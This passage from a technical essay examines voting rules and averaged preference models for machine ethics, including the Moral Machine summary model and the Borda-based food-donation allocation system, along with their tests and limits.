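All of this applies to one random utility model, but a population of different voters is a mixture of many. A mixture of Thurstone-Mosteller models is generally not a Thurstone-Mosteller model. Under a single one, a majority prefers a to b exactly when μₐ is higher than μ_b, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. But if three equal groups of voters have almost no noise and the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that majority votes over several random utility models with independent noise can produce stronger cycles than any single such model allows.

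The five voters who ranked three colours (two with a, c, b and three with b, a, c) show what averaging does to a disagreement between rules. Suppose their modal utilities are evenly spaced:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two voters | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of three voters | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

If we mix the five models without averaging them, about 41 percent of the predicted ballots put a above b. Plurality and Copeland elect b and the Borda count elects a, as with the original ballots. Averaging the models into the summary model turns that minority into a majority of Φ(0.4), or about 66 percent, so all three rules elect a.

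The summary also doesn't always give the same winner as the Borda count on the mixture. If the three voters gave b a utility of 6 instead of 4, the predicted ballots would hardly change, and a would still win the Borda count on the mixture. But b's average utility would rise to 3.6, so b would win under every rule applied to the summary.

The theorem therefore shows that the voting rule makes little difference once the averaging is done. It doesn't show that every rule would have reached the same result from the voters' own rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that a mixture of a few models might represent the population better than a single one, but they say that their theory wouldn't cover a mixture and that they don't know how best to aggregate one. They also compared the averaged model's winners with those the Borda count chose from the individual models'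 predicted rankings, and the two usually matched.

### Adding and removing alternatives

A car may face five possible outcomes one day and three of the same five the next. Noothigattu and colleagues want its choices to be consistent. They call a model and a voting rule stable together if, whenever a subset of the outcomes includes at least one winner from the larger set, the subset's winners are exactly the earlier winners that remain.

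On ordinary profiles the Borda count is not stable. In their example, half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter for each half, the scores are:

| | x | y | u | w | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five alternatives | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only w, x and y | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – |

x wins from the full set, but y wins once u and v are gone, because they no longer add to x's lead over y on the first ballot. Copeland has the same problem. x and y tie head to head, and x wins from the full set only because it beats both u and v.

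The summary model avoids this problem because it gives each alternative a score, β̄·x, that depends only on its own features. Removing u and v therefore can't change the scores of x and y. Borda and Copeland always select exactly the alternatives with the highest such score when given the profile that the summary model generates, so both rules are stable with this model.

Plurality shows why swap dominance alone isn't enough. In another of their examples, 35 of 100 voters rank a > b > c, 35 rank b > a > c, and ten each rank c > a > b, a > c > b, and b > c > a. Here a swap-dominates b, but the two tie with 45 first places each. If c is removed, a wins by 55 to 45, so b drops out of the winning set even though it is still available.

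A stable summary can't always match the Borda count. If the voters in the example have evenly spaced utilities from 4 down to 0, the averages are 3 for x and 2.5 for y, and the summary chooses x from both sets. The Borda count on the voters' own rankings chooses x from one set and y from the other, so any method that gives each alternative a fixed score must disagree with it at least once. This disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in the summary, since many people would see the reversal as a fault in the Borda count. The summary doesn't conflict with Arrow's theorem, because the averages use the sizes of utilities as well as the rankings.

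### Majority and position dominance

Swap dominance is a demanding condition. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) study two weaker conditions, both of which swap dominance implies. Alternative a majority-dominates b if at least as many voters rank a above b as rank b above a. It position-dominates b if, for every number j, at least as many voters put a in their top j places as put b there.

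Each relation suits a different family of rules. Every rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, as the Borda count does, respects position dominance, meaning it never selects an alternative while rejecting one that position-dominates it. When majorities form a cycle, Condorcet methods such as Kemeny and Nanson can select an alternative while rejecting one that majority-dominates it. If a model rules out cycles, these methods all select the alternatives that beat or tie with every other alternative.

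The two relations can point to different winners even when each puts all the alternatives in a clear order. Fioravanti and colleagues give a profile that amounts to eleven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Alternative a beats both b and c by 6 to 5, so it majority-dominates them. But five voters rank b first while four rank a first, and nine rank b in their top two while eight rank a there. So b position-dominates a, and b wins the Borda count by 14 to 12.

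This can't happen under a single random utility model of the usual kind. Fioravanti and colleagues extend the earlier proof from normal and Gumbel noise to other distributions in the exponential family, including the Poisson, gamma and binomial. In each case one number per alternative fixes the order, and both kinds of dominance follow that order. They argue that this agreement among voting rules helps to justify the system's decisions, since a designer can appeal to the good properties of many rules at once. That seems too generous, because the rules agree as a result of the model containing only one order. A designer who cites Copeland's properties is relying on majorities in the summary model, which may differ from those among the voters.

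### How minorities fare

Averaging has a more specific cost for people with unusual views. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups whose members all share their group's weights. They give both sets of weights the same length and assume that the differences between alternatives are spread evenly in all directions. The groups then disagree about a share of pairs equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. For a minority of 30 percent, their formula gives these results:

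| Angle between the groups' weights | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than 30 percent of disputes, and its share falls as the disagreement grows. That is still more than it would win under the Borda count, the standard averaging is judged against. With two alternatives, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the minority would lose every dispute.

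The minority loses that advantage when people answer strategically. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly match its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that if both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. This is a serious objection to using people's reported weights to govern a real car. It matters less for the existing data, because the website's original purpose was to study how people make such decisions.

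A designer could instead draw a person at random and use that person's weights. The minority would then win 30 percent of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying, but one stranger's opinions would decide everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model that chooses probabilistically can match this lottery's average effects on people's welfare, so a designer would not have to hand every decision to one person.

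Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to train a Plackett-Luce model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on 100 answers from every country. In each of 100 rounds, each country's model voted for its top choice among 100 alternatives, which the researchers had generated to provoke disagreement. The combined model chose the alternative with the most votes in 84 percent of rounds. Voting rules designed to give groups a proportional share of the decisions satisfied the countries much more equally than the combined model did. The researchers pooled answers instead of averaging weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about the system of Noothigattu and colleagues. It suggests that giving every country the same number of answers is not enough to blend their views in proportion.

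### Uninformed respondents and thin data

Visitors to a website may know little about the dilemmas or click through them quickly. Noothigattu and colleagues accept this, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out in the third and fourth steps. They are probably right about careless answers. Someone who clicks at random is as likely to seem to favour a feature as to oppose it, so many such people should shrink the averaged weights without changing their proportions much. Noothigattu and colleagues also mention a later project on food donations, in which the voters were involved in the work and answered thoughtfully.

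Combining many people's answers doesn't cancel the errors they share. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the Moral Machine's format created the apparent wish to treat lives unequally, for example by sparing the young before the old. Its dilemmas forced respondents to choose one group or the other, and studies with a revised format produced results that challenge the original finding. If Bigman and Gray are right, nearly everyone's answers contain the bias.

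Fourteen answers per person are also too few for an accurate model of each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that predicts choices better by treating voters' weights as draws from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. Estimating the average may take much less data. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that one comparison per voter is enough to recover a population's average weights, provided that everyone's weights have the same length and researchers can choose comparisons in any direction. Researchers need more than one comparison per voter to learn how widely the weights vary, but with two they can recover the whole distribution. A plain average therefore discards information about disagreement that even sparse answers can contain.

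Better data would not settle which features belong in the model. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and note that the alternatives leave out the probability and severity of injuries. Removing a feature means deciding in advance that nobody's opinion about it will count. The researchers hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to use the averaged preferences only in cases those principles don't resolve.

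## Testing the combined model against the Borda count

A summary model can be tested against a vote by finding the vote's winner for each dilemma in a set and counting how often the model picks the same alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Borda count to find the winners and called the share of matches "accuracy". Their accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with the Borda count, which may or may not be the best rule for the purpose.

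### Tests on simulated voters

The researchers began with simulated voters, whose preferences they knew exactly. Each voter had ten weights drawn from a bell curve around a common average. For each test case, they took five alternatives, sampled rankings from every voter's random utility model, averaged the resulting profiles and applied the Borda count to get the correct winner.

The first test measured how well the algorithm learned voters' preferences. Twenty voters made noisy comparisons of pairs of alternatives, and the algorithm estimated their weights. The researchers then repeated the Borda count with the estimates. The winner was correct in 84.3 percent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4 percent with 100.

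A separate test measured the effect of averaging alone, by giving the algorithm the true weights. Agreement rose with the number of voters, reaching 93.9 percent. The researchers then varied the set-up:

| Set-up | Learning, 30 comparisons | Learning, 100 comparisons | Averaging alone, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 voters when learning, 5 alternatives, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 40 voters when learning | 89.3% | 94.9% | – |
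| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

Doubling the number of features made learning much harder, since the same 30 answers had to determine twice as many weights. Doubling the number of voters helped, presumably because some of their errors cancelled out. Neither test covers a summary built from estimated weights, which is what a real system would use.

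### Sampling the Moral Machine's voters

Nobody knows the correct winners for the Moral Machine, because its 1.3 million respondents never ranked the same alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues could therefore test only the averaging step. They used their fitted models of the respondents as the voters.

Computing every model's profile would have taken far too long, so they estimated the average profile by sampling:

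1. Pick a respondent at random.
2. Draw a noisy utility for each alternative from that respondent's model, and sort the alternatives by utility.
3. Repeat, and apply the Borda count to the sampled rankings.

Sampling rankings from the models introduces error, as in an opinion poll. With two alternatives and n sampled rankings, the standard error of the share that places a given alternative first is at most 0.5/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 rankings.

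Across 3,000 test cases, the summary model and the sampled Borda count chose the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives. Agreement fell gradually as the number of alternatives grew, reaching 95.1 percent with ten.

### Two mild preferences against a strong one

The two methods can disagree. Suppose three voters' utility gaps between a and b are +1, +1 and −3, where a positive gap favours a. The average is −0.33, so the summary model picks b. But the probabilities that the voters prefer a are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.001, which average 0.56. With two alternatives, the Borda count picks the one with the larger share of votes, so it picks a.

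The table shows what happens as the third voter's preference for b gets stronger.

| Third voter's gap | Average gap | Summary picks | Average probability of preferring a | Borda picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.33 | a | 0.61 | a |
| −2 | 0 | tie | 0.57 | a |
| −3 | −0.33 | b | 0.56 | a |
| −10 | −2.67 | b | 0.56 | a |

Averaging weights puts no limit on the effect of intensity, so one voter with large enough weights can outweigh any number of others. The Borda count limits this effect, because the most the third voter can do is rank b first every time. But intensity still has some effect when the ballots come from noisy models. If the first two voters had gaps of 0.5 instead of 1, they would rank b first more often by chance, and b would win the Borda count with 54 percent.

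If the three utilities are on the same scale, b gives more average utility and the Borda count makes the worse choice. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits how bad such choices can be when many voters follow a Plackett-Luce model. It proves that the best achievable average utility is at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times what the Borda winner provides, where β measures how closely votes follow utilities. The limit is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 5.1 when β is 5. Earlier work showed that the worst case really does grow roughly in proportion to β. More decisive voters can make the loss larger because a mild preference then produces almost the same ballots as a strong one.

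In the Moral Machine system, however, a large gap may result only from consistent answers. Limiting the third voter's influence is therefore only a precaution, and it also limits the influence of people who do have more at stake.

### Why the two methods usually agree

With two alternatives, the methods can disagree only if the voters' gaps are asymmetric around their average. Suppose the gaps are symmetric around an average m > 0, which favours a. Each voter with a gap of m + s then has a counterpart with a gap of m − s. Their probabilities of preferring a, Φ(m + s) and Φ(m − s), add up to more than 1, so a also gets more than half the votes.

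The simulated voters' weights were drawn from a normal distribution, so their gaps were symmetric apart from random variation in a small sample. With enough such voters, the summary model's choice beats every other alternative head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner. The mismatches with five alternatives must therefore come from having too few voters or from the fact that the Borda and Condorcet winners can differ. A population with a large camp and a small camp that cares much more would have been a harder test of averaging.

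The assumed pattern of errors can also affect which method performs best in a simulation. In *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics*, Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2017) simulated judges who each had a 10 percent chance of reporting the true ranking of four items. When every wrong report was as close as possible to the truth, the Borda count, which orders items by average rank, soon recovered the true ranking almost every time. When all 23 wrong rankings were equally likely, it did worst of the five methods tested and was right less than half the time even with 100 judges. Choosing the most common ranking did best in that case but very badly when the wrong reports were close to the truth.

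### Fitted models are not people

The reference votes in the Moral Machine test came from the fitted models, so the test can't show whether those models represent the respondents well. Each respondent gave about 14 answers, and each model has 23 weights. In the simulation, even 30 answers for 20 weights produced the right winner only 74.6 percent of the time. The Moral Machine has far more voters, which helps cancel out individual errors but not errors shared by all the models. If the fitting procedure wrongly gave everyone a strong preference for saving dogs, the summary and the reference vote would both favor saving dogs, and the test would count this as agreement.

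Limited data can even increase the measured agreement between the summary model and the reference vote. Suppose three equal groups have true gaps of +1, +1 and −3, and each person's estimated gap has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The errors cancel in the average gap, so the summary model still picks b. But they lower predicted support for a from 84 to 67 percent in the first two groups and raise it only from almost zero to 9 percent in the third. Overall, predicted support for a falls from 56 to 48 percent, so the reference vote also picks b, even though a Borda count of people's actual preferences would pick a.

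This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and don't favour either alternative, which may not be true of real estimates. Still, with 14 answers per person, this effect could explain some of the 98.2 percent agreement.

A better test would be to ask a new sample of people to rank the alternatives in each dilemma, apply the Borda count to their ballots, and compare the result with the model's output. A thousand people would be enough to identify the winner of a 55 to 45 split with near certainty. This would test the learning and the averaging together, but any bias in how the dilemmas were presented would still affect the results.

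*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind for elections. A language model predicts whether a survey respondent voted Democrat or Republican from their age, education, ideology and other details. The researchers can query it several times per person and take the majority answer, so that each person still has one vote. They then compare predicted and reported totals within each demographic group. Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching individuals, because the totals stay the same if ten Democrats are mistaken for Republicans and ten Republicans for Democrats. But the comparison tests predictions against what people reported, and it can show that a model works well for one group and badly for another.

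### Easy and hard test cases

Choosing at random would match the Borda winner half the time with two alternatives and a tenth of the time with ten. One can allow for this by calculating

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect agreement. The Moral Machine results become 0.964 with two alternatives and 0.946 with ten, so the larger cases were only slightly harder for the summary model once luck is taken out.

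Random choice is a very weak baseline, however. Plurality counts only first-place votes, yet *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* found that it chose the Borda winner in 74 percent of elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, cite agreement of about 76 percent between plurality and a version of the Borda count in American elections, the lowest for any two methods in the comparison. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* found strong agreement among plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet's method in four five-candidate elections of the American Psychological Association.

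The summary model's 95.1 percent agreement is well above the plurality figures, but the results come from different cases. Running plurality on the same 3,000 dilemmas would show how much of that agreement a crude rule could achieve.

A method's score depends heavily on how many of the test elections lack a Condorcet winner. In the mixed collection of elections, agreement between most pairs of rules was 27 to 48 percentage points lower when there was no Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) found only two such elections among 538 American ones, but more than a quarter of 22,309 online polls had no Condorcet winner. The same method could therefore score very well on the American elections and noticeably worse on the polls.

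Moral dilemmas vary in the same way. When Chandak and colleagues drew Moral Machine alternatives at random, their models of different countries usually had very similar preferences. On dilemmas chosen to divide the countries, their combined model matched the most popular alternative 84 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for random choice. The 84 percent figure isn't directly comparable with 95.1 percent, but it suggests that a high score on ordinary dilemmas may be a poor guide to performance on the most divisive ones.

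### Four measures of agreement

Checking whether the combined model and the Borda count pick the same winner is a natural measure for a car, which can carry out only one action. But it ignores the rest of the ranking, so it treats a choice that almost won the vote the same as one that came last.

The 21 voters from the first comparison of voting rules show how other measures can lead to a different conclusion. Their Borda scores are 44 for q, 38 for r, 24 for p and 20 for s. Eight voters rank p first and the other thirteen rank it last. Suppose Model X ranks the alternatives q, s, p, r, and Model Y ranks them r, q, p, s.

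| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Random ranking, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner as Borda | yes | no | 25% of the time |
| Kendall tau with the Borda ranking | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Borda points lost by the model's choice | 0 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Pairs ordered as p's eight supporters order them | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pairs ordered as the other thirteen order them | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

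Kendall tau is the Kendall tau distance converted to a scale from −1 to 1. If two rankings order D of the N pairs differently, it equals 1 − 2D/N. Model X reverses three of the six pairs, so it scores 0, the average for a random ranking. Model Y reverses only q and r, so it scores 2/3. A stricter measure would require the whole ranking to match, which a random ranking of four alternatives would do with probability 1/24.

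Model X is better if the only task is to pick a winner from these four alternatives. If q might become unavailable, Model Y is much safer, because it would select r, while Model X would select s, the alternative with the fewest points. Matching winners is generally easier than matching rankings. In the mixed collection of elections, most rules usually agreed on the winner, but only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny produced rankings with an average correlation above 0.5.

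The number of Borda points lost measures how serious a mismatch is. Dividing a candidate's score by 63, the largest possible score, gives the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers that candidate to a randomly chosen rival. This probability is 70 percent for q and 60 percent for r. Model Y's choice of r therefore lowers it by ten percentage points, whereas choosing s would lower it by 38.

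Subgroup agreement compares the model with a separate Borda count for each group. The thirteen voters' ranking is q, r, s, p, and the eight voters' is p, r, q, s. The overall Borda ranking matches five of the six pairs for the larger group and three for the smaller, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still serve the groups unequally. Model Y matches four pairs for each group. Measures of agreement cannot determine whether this makes Y better, because that depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the vote or to spread satisfaction more evenly.

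A high overall score can hide poor results for a minority. In the two-group population of Feffer and colleagues, if a 30 percent minority has weights at 120 degrees to the majority's, the averaged weights are about 25 degrees from the majority's and 95 degrees from the minority's. By their formula, a model with the averaged weights agrees with the majority on 86 percent of pairs but with the minority on only 47 percent, which is worse than chance. If everyone votes without noise, the majority decides every pair, so the model's agreement with the Borda count is also 86 percent.

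### Near-ties

When two alternatives have nearly equal Borda scores, a small change in the sample can reverse the reference result. Among the 21 voters, q leads r by six points. If a researcher sampled 21 rankings at random from that profile, r would finish ahead of q about 15 percent of the time. With 200 sampled rankings, this would happen about 0.2 percent of the time. So even a model that always chose the true Borda winner would appear to make mistakes if the reference sample were small.

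Sampling more rankings from the same voters can remove this error, but it doesn't help if the choice of voters is uncertain. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) predicts how each user would rank a set of responses to a question, then repeatedly draws juries from those users and applies several voting rules. For a question about gender equality, one response won the Borda count in all 200 draws of one type of jury, but for another type, the most frequent winner won only 55 percent of the draws. A method that always gives the same answer could therefore match the Borda winner at most 55 percent of the time for that second type of jury.

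Researchers can estimate the highest agreement to expect from a model by applying the reference rule to different samples of voters and comparing the results. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits the ballots of real elections and measures how much each rule's rankings differ between the parts. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule produced no disagreement, though not always the same rule. Every rule showed substantial disagreement only in elections with many candidates. For the Moral Machine, researchers could run the Borda count on two independent samples of respondents. If the two winners matched in 96 percent of ten-alternative cases, a combined model that matched the Borda winner in 95.1 percent would have almost no room to improve.

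Exact ties also need a convention. If the Borda count ties a and b and the model picks a, a researcher can count a match, count half a match, or break the tie by a fixed order. In the mixed collection of elections, ties were broken by a fixed order. The rules returned tied winners in about 5 percent of those elections, and far more often when there was no Condorcet winner. When agreement is as high as 98.2 percent, how a researcher treats a few percent of cases could matter more than the difference between two models.

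## Voting with predicted preferences

The Moral Machine system combines its voters' preferences into one model because a car doesn't have time to consult a million voters. With fewer voters and more time, a system can keep a separate model of each person, predict how each would rank the alternatives, and count the predicted rankings as ballots. Researchers call this virtual democracy. The choice of voting rule matters again because predicted ballots can conflict, as real ones do, and some predictions will be wrong.

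In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They needed a rule for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation, such as a food pantry or housing authority, receives each donation of surplus food.

### A model of prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter has their own true ranking and treat the software's prediction as a noisy copy of it, whereas Condorcet's noisy voters were all trying to report the same true order. They use the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is its Kendall tau distance from the voter's true ranking and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Predictions are nearly perfect when φ is close to 0 and nearly random when it is close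 to 1.

The same model describes software that orders each pair of alternatives correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ) and starts again whenever these orderings form a cycle. The software is therefore much less likely to reverse two alternatives that are far apart in the true ranking than two neighbours.

This complicates the step from measured accuracy to φ. The food-donation models predicted about 90 percent of pairwise choices correctly, but that figure mixes close calls with easy ones. Kahng and colleagues suppose that it applies to the top alternative and the one in position κ of the voter's true ranking. The accuracy A is then

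A = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

The same test score can correspond to very different amounts of noise, depending on κ. At an accuracy of 90 percent, φ is one ninth if κ is 2 and about 0.72 if κ is 10. When κ is 10, the software orders neighbours correctly only 58 percent of the time.

Their main theorem concerns two alternatives x and y, with x ahead in the Borda count of the true rankings. For any accuracy above one half and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that if x's average score per voter exceeds y's by at least 2Tκ log κ, the Borda count of the predicted rankings also puts x ahead with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake thus shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

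The required lead doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. It may be small compared with the differences possible among hundreds of recipients, whose average scores can be hundreds of points apart. With three alternatives, average scores can differ by at most two points, so the theorem may guarantee nothing.

### Why close majorities flip

Kahng and colleagues prove a second theorem about rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent order, including the Copeland and Kemeny rules. For any amount of noise, there are some profiles with large majorities on every pair for which such a rule will almost certainly return a different ranking from the predictions than from the actual preferences. Their construction has the same form as the five-voter profile for which Borda and Copeland gave different results.

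Suppose 550 voters rank b, a, c and 450 rank a, c, b, and let φ be one half. The software then orders two adjacent choices in a voter's ranking correctly 67 percent of the time, and the voter's first and last choices correctly 76 percent of the time.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 450 to 550 | 526 to 474 |
| a against c | 1,000 to 0 | 667 to 333 |
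| b against c | 550 to 450 | 569 to 431 |
| Copeland order | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| Borda scores of a, b, c | 1,450; 1,100; 450 | 1,193; 1,043; 764 |
| Borda order | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The majority for b disappears because b's supporters rank a immediately below it, while a's supporters rank b last. The software reverses 183 of the 550 votes for b over a, but only 107 of the 450 votes for a over b. In about 96 percent of sets of 1,000 predictions, a would beat b. At this noise level, the predictions overturn any majority for b smaller than 61 percent. With the same pattern of disagreement over a long list, that threshold would approach 75 percent.

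The Borda count still works because the errors affect its scores almost evenly. With three alternatives, a true first, second or third place earns an average of 1.43, 1 or 0.57 predicted points instead of 2, 1 or 0. The steps are still equal, so every lead shrinks to three sevenths of its size and the order stays the same. With four alternatives, the averages are 2.27, 1.76, 1.24 and 0.73. These steps are slightly unequal, so a very small Borda lead can reverse no matter how many voters there are. This is one reason the theorem requires a minimum lead.

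Robustness here means only that a rule picks the same winner from predicted preferences as from true ones. For someone who thinks b should win because a majority prefers it, the Borda count picks the wrong winner even when every prediction is perfect. The theorems show that this person can't safely run Copeland on raw predictions, but they don't show that a is the better choice. If φ were known, one could recover the true majority of 55 to 45 from the predicted shares, though this would be hard in practice because some people are much easier to predict than others.

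Kahng and colleagues expect the guarantee to extend beyond Borda to any rule that awards more points for each higher place. They chose Borda partly because it is practical and easy to explain.

They tested it in simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. With φ at 0.3 or below, the predicted and true Borda orders agreed on every pair. At 0.4, even the closest pairs swapped less than 1 percent of the time. At 0.9, the closest pairs swapped about 40 percent of the time, but the rate fell quickly as the true gap grew.

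Those simulations did not include a majority rule. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) compares Borda with Copeland on 1,000 voters and seven alternatives, using Mallows noise around a single shared ranking, and finds that both rules recover that ranking almost equally well. This is expected because such noise can't turn a unanimous preference into a majority for the opposite. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves the same upper limit on lost utility for both rules under a different noise model. Copeland's weakness therefore appears only under certain patterns of disagreement, and how often real groups have them is an empirical question.

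### Allocating donated food

The charity's staff matched donations to organisations by hand, and a dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 in a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the year the researchers spent building a replacement for this process with the people involved.

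There were 23 voters, counting a couple who took part together as one. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. The questions described the type of food and seven features of each organisation:

- travel time from the donor;
- number of clients;
- clients' access to fresh food;
- median income in the neighbourhood;
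- poverty rate;
- weeks since the last donation;
- donations received in the past three months.

The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, as in the Moral Machine system. Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten said the fitted model represented their beliefs better, and five chose their own rule.

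The fitted models correctly predicted between 56 and 94 percent of a person's answers to 50 new questions. The average was 83 percent, somewhat below the 90 percent in the theoretical analysis. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a participant's true ranking. One employee's answers to the paired questions emphasised travel time, but the rule she wrote favoured poorer areas. She eventually chose the fitted model as more realistic, and in doing so she was deciding what to value as much as reporting what she already valued.

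All but one participant thought that some groups should have more say than others. The researchers averaged the participants' proposed weights and divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Voters | Group's share of the vote | Share per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
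| Food donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

With these weights, prediction errors cancel out less well than they would if all voters had equal weight. If all the models are equally noisy, the errors cancel out only about as well as they would among 12 equally weighted voters. An error in one employee's model also has more than eight times the effect of the same error in a donor's model.

When a donation arrives, each model ranks every eligible organisation, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with each one's Borda score as a share of the maximum, its average rank in each group and the features on which it stands out. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

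Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its top choices with the staff's decisions.

| | Staff | Borda system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index; 0 is perfect equality, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
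| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality index of 32, but it didn't favour poorer areas. The Borda system improved both fairness and distance in this test, even though the two can conflict. The test was a simulation, so it couldn't show whether organisations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have signed up to drive it. It also didn't try another voting rule. Plurality or Copeland might have produced much of the same improvement, since every group's average model gave weight to both distance and need.

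Participants generally liked the Borda count. Five appreciated that it gave every organisation a score, and four associated it with democracy, although the researchers had avoided that word. This is limited evidence in its favour, because three participants found it hard to think of an alternative. Seven also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the twelve recommendations often included none of these first choices, a known drawback of rules that reward broad acceptability. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access, though she still considered the system fair.

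### Choices that are not on the list

A person who answers paired questions can say which pantry should get the bread, but can't suggest that the charity hire drivers so that distance stops mattering. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this objection more generally, using school assignment as its example. It argues that systems built on individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. A family's ranking of schools, for instance, doesn't include the family's views on why some schools are so much worse than others.

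The food-donation project partly addresses this objection. Its features came from earlier interviews with the people involved, who could also write their own rules, discuss the voting method and decide how much weight each group should have. Building the models also changed how some of them saw the organisation's work. For example, one employee learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed.

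But the researchers still chose which features to keep, partly based on the data they had, and the system could only allocate donations among existing recipients. The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for clients and that clients rarely knew how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Virtual democracy seems suited to frequent, similar decisions whose purpose people broadly accept, but it is a poor way to find out whether they accept that purpose.

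### Language models as predictors of votes

Fitting a model to each person requires dozens of answers from that person and a fixed list of features. A language model can read a proposal in ordinary words and a short description of a voter, so it might predict how people who have answered few or no questions would vote on new proposals.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well language models predict people's policy choices. They used data from 267 volunteers who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates. The researchers trained six models on some participants' choices, along with details such as age, education and political orientation, and used them to predict the choices of others. The best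 model, LLaMA-2, predicted about 77 percent of choices correctly. The models' predictions were usually more accurate than assuming that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's.

The researchers combined the choices by computing each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. This score was inspired by the Borda count, and because the website drew the pairs at random, it estimates the normalised Borda score. Win rates from a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained only around 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions improved the result by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

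This result is useful for small samples, but the benchmark was the 267 volunteers, not the Brazilian public. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. Some models also changed their answers in more than 30 percent of cases when the two policies switched places in the question.

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) set a harder task by asking GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to vote in place of 180 students, who had themselves voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. On ranked ballots, voters listed five projects in order, giving five points to the first and one to the last. The researchers also tried approval ballots and ballots on which voters divided ten points among the projects.

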